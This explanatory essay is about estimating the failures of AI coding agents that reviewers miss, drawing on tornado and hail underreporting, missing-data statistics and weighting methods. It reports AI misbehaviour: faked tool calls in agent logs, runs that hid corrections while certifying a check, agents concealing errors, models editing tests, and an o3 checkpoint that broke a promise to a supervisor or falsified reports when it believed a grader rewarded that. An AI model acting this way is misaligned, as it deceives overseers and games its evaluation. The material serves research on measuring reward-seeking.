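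The log can make a review look more thorough than it was. A file counts as touched once a run reads one line of it, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the text. Even reading all of the text does not guarantee a real check. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, some runs corrected the faulty step without saying so when they restated it, and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. An agent may also tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The log should therefore come from software the agent cannot control.

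The rates do not apply to other work, because the researchers built large, tangled collections when simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. A developer should run the comparison on their own tasks, and can later use it in training by scoring the report separately from the result (see "Auditing a random sample and scoring the report separately").

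### Training and grading on two records of the same events

A log can show that an agent skipped a file, but it often can't show that the agent's program returns a wrong total. For errors like the wrong total, a developer may have two imperfect records of the same tasks, such as users' bug reports and automated test results. In this test, the developer trains one model on each record to predict which tasks failed, then scores both models against both records on tasks left out of training.

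Suppose that, for Agent A's 1,000 tasks, one model is trained on reviewers' reports and another on complete checks, and that each failure leaves enough traces in the code for a model to recognise it. The model trained on reports will flag crashes, which reviewers usually report, and pass silent failures, which they usually miss. The model trained on complete checks will flag both. The table shows how often each model's verdicts match the reports and how often they match the complete checks.

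| | Graded against reports | Graded against complete checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reports, flags only crashes | 94% | 85% |
| Trained on complete checks, flags every failure | 85% | 100% |

The second model is right about every task but scores lower against the reports. Reviewers did not record 150 of the 300 failures, so 150 of its correct warnings count as false alarms. A developer with only the reports would choose the model that ignores silent failures and feel confident in its 94% score. Testing it on new tasks would not help if the same reviewers graded them, because they would miss the same kinds of failures. A developer therefore cannot tell whether the training record is biased from a good score against that record.

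Meteorologists have run this test on real data. *Assessing the Impact of Biased Target Variables on Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares two records of severe hail in the United States: local storm reports, which depend on population much as tornado counts do, and weather-radar estimates of the largest hail size. The researchers trained models on each record to predict severe hail from the output of the Warn-on-Forecast System, which simulates thunderstorms over the next few hours, and graded the models against both records.

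The model trained on each record performed best against that record. A forecaster judged by storm reports would therefore score better with a model trained on reports, whether or not that model predicts hail better. The study warns that a radar-trained model may look worse simply because reports are the standard of comparison.

All the models, including those trained on reports, scored better against radar than against reports. The study attributes the improvement in the report-trained model to hail at night, which radar captures better. When the model predicted hail overnight and nobody reported any, the forecast counted as a false alarm against the storm reports, but the radar record often showed matching hail. So the model had learned to predict some hail that reports miss, even though it was trained on reports.

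A reward model may reproduce reviewers' blind spots more faithfully than a weather model would reproduce gaps in hail reports. Whether somebody reports hail depends partly on the hour and on who lives nearby, and a weather model that is given mainly the physical state of a storm has limited means of learning that pattern. But reviewers notice or miss a software failure depending on things like error messages, which are in the text that the reward model reads, so it can learn which failures they overlook.

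Forecasts can score higher against radar without radar being closer to the truth. The study attributes the higher scores to the radar estimates matching the forecasting system more consistently in space and time, and does not settle which approach better predicts actual hail. The agreement may also arise because the forecasting system takes in radar data every 15 minutes, as Flora and colleagues describe. Similarly, if a developer compares user ratings with the verdicts of an AI judge trained on user ratings, the two may agree because they share the same errors.

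Combining the reports with the radar estimates did not significantly improve the hail models, perhaps because each record has its own errors that do not cancel out. Adding observers of the same kind also has limits. If a second team of reviewers independently checked agent A's work, with the same chances of noticing each failure, the two teams together would record about 198 of the 300 failures. The measured failure rate would rise from 15% to about 20%, still well below the true rate of 30%, and silent failures would make up only 27% of recorded failures, although they are half of all failures.

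The warning sign in this test is a model that scores much better on its own record than on the other. The gap shows that the records differ, but not which is wrong. If both records miss the same events, all four scores can be high and the test won't reveal the omission. Storm forecasters face a similar problem. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) acknowledges that storm reports are error-prone but describes them as the best available record for checking individual hazards. A software team can often go back and examine the tasks on which its records disagree. Tasks that failed the test suite but drew no complaint are a good place to start.

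### Randomising what reviewers can see

Comparing records can show that they disagree, but not why. Users' judgments may differ from test results because users overlook failures, or because they care about things the tests don't measure. An experiment can distinguish these causes by keeping the work fixed and changing only what users see.

The developer collects a set of finished tasks and prepares two versions of each for reviewers. The ordinary version contains what reviewers normally get, such as the agent's summary and a short log. The full version adds the complete log and the results of extra tests. Each reviewer sees only one version of a task, chosen at random. Because the work is identical, a systematic difference in average scores must come from the presentation.

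If the full version lets reviewers notice every failure, average scores fall from the observed return to the true return. Agent A drops from 0.85 to 0.70 and agent B from 0.93 to 0.65, which reverses their ranking. This result would show that the ordinary reward favours B because B is harder to check. An 80% chance of detecting A's drop at the 5% significance level requires about 120 independent reviews of each version, while a drop from 0.85 to 0.80 would require about 900. Using the same tasks in both versions reduces these numbers somewhat, but several reviews by the same person provide less information than independent ones.

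A reward can depend on reports even when its average is the same in both versions. Suppose reviewers know from A's record that only 700 of the 850 tasks without a noticed failure really succeeded, so they give each of the 850 a score of 0.82 instead of 1. A's average score is then 0.70 in both versions. But in the ordinary version, an unnoticed failure still receives the same 0.82 as a success, so the agent still gains by turning crashes into silent failures. The experiment should therefore include tasks whose outcomes the developer already knows, and report the change in score separately for successes, visible failures and silent failures. In the full version, the score for silent failures should fall and the score for successes should rise.

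A second variation tests for overjustification by adding material that contains no new information about the outcome. Reviewers might see a message confirming that an installation succeeded, either alone or followed by pages of routine progress messages from the same installation. If the longer log scores higher, an agent can raise its reward by displaying effort, and it may spend time doing so.

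The cheapest version of the experiment uses a reward model instead of reviewers. The model scores two copies of the same task's log that differ only in whether an error message appears. If the copy without the message scores higher, the reward favours hiding errors. Because this test measures what the reward model has learned from reviewers, it cannot show how reviewers would judge a fuller record that they have never seen.

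The published experiments closest to this design use AI judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's written reasoning, with its actions and the screenshots fixed, could increase the rate at which judges passed failed web tasks by as much as 90%. *GroundEval* (2026) gives one example in which an agent reported that a certain page did not exist in a company's document system. Two AI judges that saw only the question and the answer, and so could not tell whether the agent had done the search, scored it 0.90 and 0.85. One of them praised the agent for checking all the activity on the relevant date. A program that compared the agent's log with the places it should have searched gave 0.273. The gap does not measure the effect of seeing the log, because the scoring method also differed. A randomised test would give the same judge the answer with and without the log.

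With human reviewers, the main difficulty is that a longer file affects more than what they can see. They may get tired, skim, or mark the work down because it looks untidy. A third version, with an equally long log that contains no useful information, can measure that effect. The developer should also include some failures that the full log states plainly. If reviewers miss those too, they are not reading the log, and the developer can't conclude anything about the reward from similar scores on the versions. The full version must also contain the missing evidence. If neither version reveals a wrong total, scores will stay the same however badly the reward treats silent failures.

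### Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences

Randomising visibility shows what a reward depends on, but not whether a trained model has learned to pursue the approval of the grader, meaning whatever scores its work. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that has learned to help its users and one that has learned to seek high scores act alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. The last test uses cases where helping users and getting a high score require different actions.

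A simple test is to write a prompt in which the user asks for one thing and a grader rewards another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 whose user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, consider such prompts an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what the user asked only because it thinks the real grader rewards that.

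*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test that changes what a model believes before giving it a task. The researchers have an AI model write thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treat an invented fact as true, then train the tested model on them. One set of documents might say that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python programs that build lists in a single expression (a comprehension), and another might say that users prefer an explicit loop. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it, because the tested model might copy that behaviour.

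Early experiments with a single invented preference failed. The team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and used comprehensions for that reason. In the same way, a model that learns what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. To rule it out, they give the grader and another party opposite preferences, and train a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. The measure is

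grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, even if it tends to use comprehensions, because that habit affects both copies equally. A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors the users. The researchers repeated the procedure for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against the fictional EU regulation, which they expected to have little influence.

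The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

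Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the cheating was more ingrained in gpt-oss-120b.

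The main experiment followed o3 through a single training run. The team took four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages, all from before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies with different beliefs and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whichever party the grader was compared with. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, every gap should have widened, so that explanation is unlikely. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

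Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

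| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise in most attempts when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and broke it in most attempts when it believed the opposite. In one example, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid negative consequences.

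The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that they taught the model to lie. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all discuss honesty. Comparing the two copies is more informative than either figure alone, since both copies read about honesty but their documents differ in who is supposed to value it.

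This test is much harder to run than the others. It requires training the model, and each belief took about 4,600 documents. The team has published its documents, according to the discussion under *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a LessWrong post about the paper. The team had to revise its documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, so a gap of zero in a new model may mean only that the model did not adopt the beliefs. One commenter in that discussion expects the approach to work less well as models get better at spotting false information. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had not received the safety training that normally precedes release.

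A large gap is a warning about any reward with blind spots, because a model that follows the grader against its users' wishes may also exploit what the grader misses. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap repeatedly during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended, but they have not yet shown that this works. A small gap does not rule out such exploitation. Agent A learned by trial and error to hide its mistakes, without any idea of what a grader is, so changing its beliefs about the grader would not change its behaviour. It could pass this test with a gap of zero and still silently return wrong totals, which the log comparison or a full check of its work would be more likely to catch.

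## How meteorologists estimate the tornadoes that nobody reported

For hail, forecasters can compare the reports with a radar record. Most tornadoes leave no such record because they are too brief and narrow for routine instruments to resolve, as Anderson and colleagues explain. The reports include only tornadoes that people noticed, so researchers estimate the missing ones by combining the reports with a population map and some assumptions about who would have noticed a tornado.

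### Comparing town and country

In *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*, Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2019) studied tornado records for the central United States from 1975 to 2016. They divided the region into cells 10 km across and counted the recorded tornadoes in each. The counts peaked over cities, which suggested that many tornadoes in the countryside went unreported.

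As a crude first check, they divided each cell's count by the average for the 250-km square around it, because some parts of the country really do have more tornadoes than others. A value of 1 means a normal number of reports for that area. They sorted the cells by population density and averaged the values within each group. The ratio between two groups' averages estimates the ratio between their reporting probabilities. If crowded cells averaged 1.5 and nearly empty ones 0.5, a tornado in a nearly empty cell would be about a third as likely to be reported as one in a crowded cell.

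This assumes that within a 250-km square, tornadoes strike town and country equally often. Even if they do, the check gives only the ratio between reporting probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 in town and 0.3 in the country have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.2, but the second pair implies 50% more tornadoes. The check did suggest where reporting might be complete, because the averages stopped rising somewhere between about 56 and 1,000 people per square kilometre.

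### A model of the counts

A cell can also have few reports by chance. To allow for that, Potvin and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one part for how many tornadoes occur and another for how many of them people report:

N ~ negative binomial, with mean λ × p and shape α

p = m + (1 − m) × e^(−bx)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of tornadoes on record in a cell over the whole period.
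- λ is the expected number that really occurred there.
- p is the reporting probability, which tornado researchers call the reporting rate.
- α sets how strongly the counts clump together.
- x measures how far the cell's population density is below a chosen threshold. It is 0 at or above the threshold and grows by the same amount with each tenfold drop in density.
- b sets how quickly reporting declines as x grows.
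- m is the floor, the lowest reporting probability that the model allows.

With a floor of 0.3, for example, p is 1 in a populous cell, 0.65 where e^(−bx) equals one half, and close to 0.3 where hardly anyone lives.

A single thunderstorm can produce several tornadoes, so tornado counts vary more than they would if tornadoes struck independently. In that case, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variation, since its variance exceeds its mean by the square of the mean divided by α. Elsner, Jagger and Fricker (2016) also used it in *Statistical Models for Tornado Climatology*, with population density as one of the predictors.

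Potvin and colleagues tried ten variables for x, including road density, tree cover, rough terrain and distance to the nearest city. They fitted the model on nine tenths of the map, predicted the counts in the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted the whole map. Population density explained 11.6% of the variation between cells, and no other variable explained more than 7.1%. These figures are low mainly because counts in 10-km cells are very noisy. The final model explained about 16% of the variation at that scale but 73% at 50 km and over 90% at 100 km.

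In the final model, each 100-km block has its own true frequency, λ, but all blocks share one reporting curve. Blocks that contain both a town and open country help determine the curve, which the model then applies to blocks without a town.

The idea of such a curve came from wildlife surveys. Ecologists who count animals from a fixed point assume that they miss more of them at greater distances. Anderson and colleagues replaced distance with the inverse of population density, so a tornado in a sparsely populated county is treated like a distant animal. They assumed that tornadoes were equally frequent per unit of area in 19 counties around Oklahoma City. Oklahoma County, the most populous, had 74 tornadoes on record, which they estimated to be 97% to 100% of the true number. Major County, the most sparsely populated, had 30 on record. They estimated that 71 had occurred there and that between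 33% and 54% had been reported.

### The same counts from many tornadoes or few

Like agent A's recorded failure rate, the model has a weakness that statisticians call confounding. The predicted counts depend on λ and p only through their product, so doubling every λ and halving every p leaves all the predictions the same.

Potvin and colleagues ran into the problem in early experiments, when they fitted the whole model separately in each block. The estimates of both quantities jumped at the borders between blocks, although neither the weather nor people's habits change abruptly there. The researchers concluded that such estimates are meaningless unless information other than the counts constrains one of the quantities.

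They needed an anchor, a case or assumption that fixes the reporting probability somewhere. Their main anchor was the assumption that people report every tornado in cells above a certain population density. They tried several thresholds within the range from the crude check and settled on 100 people per square kilometre, because some of the others made the predicted counts for populous cells too high or too low.

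Anchoring the estimate in the cities is not enough for the western part of the region, where whole blocks are nearly empty. A low count there can mean few tornadoes or few witnesses, and the estimate depends heavily on the low end of the reporting curve. Without a lower limit, the reporting probability in parts of the west fell almost to zero and the estimated number of tornadoes rose to compensate, so the researchers added the floor, m.

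They compared floors of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and none fitted the counts better than the others. They chose 0.3 by judgement, because they thought the lower values implied too little reporting in the west, which has many storm chasers and spotters and long views across flat, treeless land.

The choice of floor matters most in the least populated places. If a block where reporting is at the floor has 60 recorded tornadoes, a floor of 0.3 implies 200 true tornadoes and a floor of 0.2 implies 300. On the researchers' maps, lowering the floor to 0.2 changed little in most of the region but raised the estimates in the west, and removing the floor raised them further. Both changes shifted "tornado alley", the belt where tornadoes are most frequent, markedly westward, which the researchers consider misleading. Raising the floor to 0.5 left the geographical pattern much the same as at 0.3.

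With the anchor in the cities and a floor of 0.3, the model estimates that people reported about 45% of the tornadoes in the region, so the true number was about 2.2 times the recorded one. The reported share was over 90% within 5 km of a city of more than 100,000 people, but had fallen below 70% at 20 to 25 km. Potvin and colleagues say that other reasonable settings change the overall figure by only a few percentage points, so the regional total is less sensitive to these choices than the map of the west is.

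### Why a good fit to the reports does not validate the correction

Cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, is the usual way to catch a bad model, but here it could test only the product of λ and p. Potvin and colleagues found that the accuracy of the predicted counts did not depend on whether they had dealt with the confounding. They left out the anchor and the floor when comparing the ten variables, since these made no difference to the scores. The high scores at 100 km show that the model predicts where reports will come from, but they would be just as high if it divided the product wrongly between λ and p.

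Suppose people in the populous cells miss one tornado in ten. Then every reporting probability should be a tenth lower and every true frequency a ninth higher. The overall reported share would be about 40% instead of 45%, but the predicted counts would stay the same.

The New York flood study by Agostini and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to test a model against reports. They compared a model that used a single reporting probability for the whole city with one in which that probability varied with the make-up of each neighbourhood. They scored both models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

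| Test | Same reporting probability everywhere | Reporting probability varies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting later reports after Hurricane Ida | 0.682 | 0.680 |
| Finding unreported floods in simulated data | 0.520 | 0.642 |

The two models performed equally well on real reports by one measure of error, while a second measure slightly favoured the model with varying probabilities. In the simulation, where the researchers knew which tracts had flooded, the model with a single probability did little better than guessing. The researchers had generated the simulated reports with varying probabilities, which gave the other model an advantage, so the result does not prove that the other model is right about New York. But a team with only the results on real reports could not have known that the choice of model mattered.

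### Strong tornadoes and a change of meaning

*Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, 2022) extended the period to 2018 and made the method less dependent on hand-picked settings. The model now estimates the threshold and the floor along with its other parameters. For all tornadoes combined, the estimated threshold was again 100 people per square kilometre, and the floor was 0.26.

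The new model replaces the separate blocks with a smooth map of true frequency. It assumes that true frequency does not follow population density, so it attributes any pattern that does to reporting. It also keeps the assumption that reporting is complete above the threshold. Both assumptions could be wrong, though the first is reasonable for tornadoes.

The researchers also fitted the model separately to tornadoes of different strengths. The Fujita scale runs from F0 to F5 and rates a tornado by the damage it does. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals, meaning that, under the model, each has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

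| Rating | On record per year | Estimated reporting rate | Estimated true number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 680 | 0.45 (0.42–0.48) | 1,544 (1,440–1,648) |
| F0 | 349 | 0.53 (0.47–0.57) | 691 (626–756) |
| F1 | 220 | 0.39 (0.35–0.42) | 562 (510–619) |
| F2 or stronger | 111 | 0.34 (0.25–0.42) | 329 (248–428) |

The strongest tornadoes have the lowest reporting rate, even though they are the easiest to see, because the rate has a different meaning in the last three rows. For all tornadoes, it is the share that somebody reported, but in those rows it also depends on how strong the record says each tornado was. A tornado strong enough to wreck houses may cross only fields, and the record will then list it as F0. That tornado is missing from the F2 count even though somebody reported it.

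The rate for a category is therefore the number of tornadoes recorded in it divided by the number that would be recorded if the whole region were as populous as the threshold. Missed and underrated tornadoes both lower the rate for F2 and above. Underrated tornadoes raise the rate for F0 because they are counted as weak ones. A bug tracker has the same two gaps if users leave some bugs unreported and file others, such as a data-loss bug, as minor glitches.

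Anderson and colleagues had already seen signs of this. In the most sparsely populated county near Oklahoma City, their model gave a detection probability of 0.62 for weak tornadoes and only 0.22 for strong ones. Near Atlanta the figures were 0.40 for weak tornadoes and almost 1 for strong ones, the order they had expected. They suspected that surveyors in rural Oklahoma had rated strong tornadoes as weak because there was little in their path to damage.

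The estimate of 329 a year is probably too low because it assumes that the ratings in populous areas are correct. The interval of 248 to 428 does not account for errors in those ratings. Reports from a city are good evidence that a tornado happened but weaker evidence of its strength, because even a city has few buildings that can show how strong the strongest winds were. Potvin and colleagues cite mobile radar measurements of 82 tornadoes, which put them on average 1.5 categories above their official ratings. Radar teams may favour strong storms, but the comparison is between two ratings of the same tornadoes.

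The threshold is also uncertain. Canadian researchers had concluded that reporting is complete at 6 or 7 people per square kilometre. Potvin and colleagues see no obvious reason why Canadians would report so much better, and suspect that confounding affected those studies. They also say their own threshold of 100 may be too low, because reported tornado counts keep rising at population densities well above it. If so, the true number of tornadoes is higher than they estimate.

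The confounding returned when they looked at change over time. In one version of the model, they added a term for steady growth, and the predicted counts were the same whether the term described better reporting or more tornadoes. When they assigned it to the tornadoes, the model estimated that true frequency had nearly doubled since 1975. They judged this wrong and fitted the simpler model to one five-year period at a time, with the threshold held fixed. In that analysis, the reporting rate roughly doubled and the true frequency showed no significant trend.

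A team tracking an agent across versions has the same difficulty. A rise in bug reports can mean that the agent got worse or that its users became more attentive.

### Duplicate reports as an anchor

To use a city as an anchor, you have to assume that people there miss nothing. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, avoid this by using repeated reports of the same incident. They prove that without the duplicates, reports like those to New York's 311 line cannot separate how often incidents happen from how readily residents report them. With duplicates, the first report of a damaged tree establishes that the problem exists. The later ones show how quickly people report a problem of that kind. For a group of similar incidents, the estimate is

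reports per day = number of later reports ÷ total days of waiting for them

The waiting time for each incident starts at the first report and ends when the city inspects the site, or after a fixed limit. The end may depend on reports already received but not on future ones. An analyst who always ended the waiting time just before the second report would count no later reports, however willing residents were to report.

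The rate also gives the chance that an incident goes unreported. If residents report a certain kind of problem once every ten days on average, and the problem lasts ten days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−1), or about 37%.

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that it typically takes 2.2 days for someone to first report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the estimates are 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. City inspectors say residents find root problems particularly hard to spot because the problems are often underground.

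Liu and colleagues suggest also using the method for software bug reports, and agent A shows how that could work. In the earlier case, two teams of reviewers check A's work independently. Each team records 150 failures, and 102 of them are on both lists, so the second team found 68% of the first team's failures. If it also found 68% of all failures, the total would be 150 ÷ 0.68, or about 221, but the true total is 300.

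The estimate is too low because most of the failures on the first list are easy to find, so the second team is likely to find them too. Separating the easy failures from the hard ones corrects this.

| Kind of failure | Found by each team | Found by both | Share found again | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 120 | 96 | 80% | 150 |
| Silent | 30 | 6 | 20% | 150 |

The correction depends on being able to sort failures by how hard they are to notice. The method does not count any silent failures that no reviewer could find, because they never get a first report.

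The reports must also be independent, so Liu and colleagues exclude private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to one another. On a public bug tracker, a user who sees that someone has already reported a bug may not report it again, which would make the estimated reporting rate too low.

### Neighbouring places and radar

Agostini and colleagues' flood model relies on the assumption that floods cluster. It uses the reports to estimate how strongly neighbouring tracts are linked. It also estimates how likely each tract was to report a flood, with probabilities ranging from about 0.1 to 0.9.

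For a coding agent, the equivalent of neighbouring tracts would be a group of similar tasks. If reviewers find that A mishandles time zones in several programs, an unreported failure in another program that uses time zones becomes more likely. The approach works less well if missing reports are clustered too. When a whole district floods and hardly anyone reports it, each tract's neighbours also look dry.

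Greco, Sherwood and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference of Severe Hail in Australia*, add a physical signal. They studied hail of more than 2 cm in south-east Queensland and modelled the chance of a report as

chance of hail, given the radar signal × chance of a report, given hail and the population density

Both factors follow S-shaped curves between 0 and 1. Earlier Australian studies had usually counted hail as severe once a radar index of hail size passed a threshold between 21 and 32 mm. In the model, the chance of severe hail is only 4% to 16% when the index is 21 mm, and 11% to 39% when it is 32 mm.

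The researchers knew of the confounding in the tornado models and tested for it. They simulated two worlds with the same expected number of reports, one with little hail and good reporting and the other with more hail and poor reporting. Their model distinguished the two every time, even when they gave it misleading starting assumptions. They attribute this to the radar signal, which varies from storm to storm while the population stays the same.

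However, the model depends on the form of its curves as well as on the radar. The simulated data came from the same kind of curves that the model assumes, and according to the paper's appendix, the two factors could be rescaled freely if the curves had an unsuitable form. Because an S-shaped curve levels off at 1, the model assumes that reporting becomes complete if enough people live in a place. This assumption is similar to the tornado researchers' anchor in the cities, but less conspicuous. On real data, the team tested the model only against held-back reports, which cannot show whether the hail estimates are right.

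Another option is to find places where somebody always looks. *Estimating the probability of hail in Canada using a lightning proxy* (Brunet and Brimelow, 2024) combines hail reports with lightning data and hourly airport weather observations. An airport observation is useful even when there is no hail, because it records that someone checked.

### Prior knowledge of the reporting rate

Sometimes an outside study has already estimated how much goes unreported. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) used such estimates for tuberculosis in Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated that the country detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. The researchers had no complete count for any of Brazil's 557 micro-regions, so they built these national figures into their model as a prior, a range of plausible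 values that the model starts from.

They made the prior range wider than the national estimates implied. In simulations, a narrow prior centered on the wrong value produced corrected counts that were wrong and showed too little uncertainty, while a wider prior usually produced a range that included the true count. The final model suggests that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. It also estimates that reporting was about a third lower in regions where few patients started treatment within a day than in regions where nearly all did.

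An AI team could take its prior from a thorough check of an earlier agent or a similar product. Complete counts for some of the current cases are better, if the team can get them, because adding fully observed counts reduced error more than making the prior more precise in simulations by Stoner and colleagues.

### What an AI team would need

The equivalent of population density is a variable that the team records for every task and that affects how likely people are to notice a failure, but not how likely the agent is to fail. Program length does not qualify, because longer programs are harder both to check and to write. The number of people who use a program is better, though it is still flawed if the agent finds popular kinds of program easier to write.

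In one simulation, Stoner and colleagues put a variable that affected the true counts in the reporting part of the model, and one that affected reporting in the part for true counts. The corrected counts were worse than if they had left both variables out. They advise omitting a variable when there is serious doubt about where it belongs.

Unlike meteorologists, an AI team can create a suitable variable by assigning short and long reviews at random, so that review length is unrelated to task difficulty. Suppose agent A fails silently on 150 of every 1,000 tasks, and a short review catches 20% of these failures while a long one catches 50%. Per 1,000 tasks, short reviews will record 30 silent failures and long ones 75. Comparing these counts, as in the crude tornado check, correctly shows that short reviews catch 40% as many failures as long ones. But if the team assumes that long reviews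 catch every failure, just as the crude check assumes that every tornado in a city is reported, it will conclude that A has 75 silent failures per 1,000 tasks instead of 150.

A real equivalent of the city is a set of tasks for which the team knows everything that went wrong, because it knew the right answers beforehand or had experts check the work completely. The team needs a complete record of each kind of failure and how serious it was, since cities are a poor guide to the strength of tornadoes even though they are a good guide to the number. The tasks should also resemble the rest of the work. Reviewers may find mistakes most easily on tasks with known answers. If so, a reporting probability measured on those tasks would be too high for the others.

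The floor on the reporting probability is harder to apply to software. Potvin and colleagues had reason to think that some people watch the sky even over the emptiest plains, but there may be nobody in a position to notice that a program returns slightly wrong totals. If some kind of failure has no chance of being reported, there are no reports to scale up, and only a direct check will find it.

The team also has to measure the reporting probability again whenever the agent changes (see "When the system being graded can change what gets reported"). Reviewers catch half of agent A's failures on average. If the team applied that figure to agent B, whose failures are all silent, it would estimate 140 failures from B's 70 reports, when B actually has 350.

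## Estimating outcomes when the missing ones differ from the recorded ones

The tornado researchers based their estimates on cities, where they assumed people report every tornado. Statisticians have several other ways to estimate what a record leaves out. Each requires knowledge that the record does not contain, so the choice of method depends mostly on what the analyst knows about how the gaps arose.

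### Why the record cannot show whether the missing cases are different

Researchers cannot use the recorded data to test whether data are missing not at random, so they cannot choose a method on the basis of such a test. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any model in which the chance of a gap depends on the missing value, there is another in which it does not, and both fit the recorded data equally well.

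In the spreadsheet, reviewers recorded 700 of agent A's tasks as successes and 150 as failures, and left 150 cells empty. One analyst assumes that the empty cells resemble the filled ones, so about 26 of them are failures and the overall failure rate is 17.6%. Another assumes that they are all failures, which makes the rate 30%. Both assumptions fit the spreadsheet exactly. More tasks would not help show which is right, because the assumptions differ only about outcomes that nobody recorded.

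The general proof uses the same idea. A fitted model describes the recorded values, the pattern of gaps and the missing values, but only the first two descriptions can be checked against the data. Molenberghs and colleagues replace the description of the missing values with the one that would hold if the data were missing at random, and the fit stays the same.

One example is a survey of 2,074 people taken a month before Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia. The government would count anyone who stayed at home as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share of people who favoured independence and would also vote. Many respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Nine models of these missing answers put the share anywhere from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine reproduced the recorded answers exactly but differed widely about the missing ones. The missing-at-random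 counterparts of those four models all gave 89.2%, close to the actual result of 88.5%.

Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting with a missing-at-random model. But they learned which estimate was good from the vote, not from the survey. Undecided Slovenians may well have resembled the decided ones, whereas a developer who knows that reviewers overlook wrong totals has good reason to think A's unrecorded failures are different.

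Despite the theorem, the data can rule out some models. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that some models of data missing not at random restrict what the record can look like, so a record that violates those restrictions rules the model out. Other models still remain, including a missing-at-random model that fits the record.

### Inverse probability weighting

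If the reporting probabilities are known, the correction is simple. Each recorded failure counts as one divided by its chance of being recorded:

estimated failures = Σ 1 / pᵢ, summed over the recorded failures

Each visible failure on A's record counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 failures, and each silent one counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The estimated total is 120/0.8 + 30/0.2 = 300 failures, which is correct.

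A modest error in a small probability has a large effect on the estimate. If the team wrongly believes that reviewers notice silent failures with probability 0.3, the estimate is 150 + 100 = 250. If it believes the probability is 0.1, the estimate is 150 + 300 = 450. An equal error for visible failures has a much smaller effect. Using 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8 gives about 321 or 283.

Chance also matters more. Even with the right probabilities, the estimate for A would typically be off by about 25 failures, mostly because each silent failure reviewers happen to notice adds 5 to the total. If they noticed only 2% of silent failures, they would record about three, each counting as 50, and the typical error would be about 86. If they noticed none, there would be no recorded silent failures to weight.

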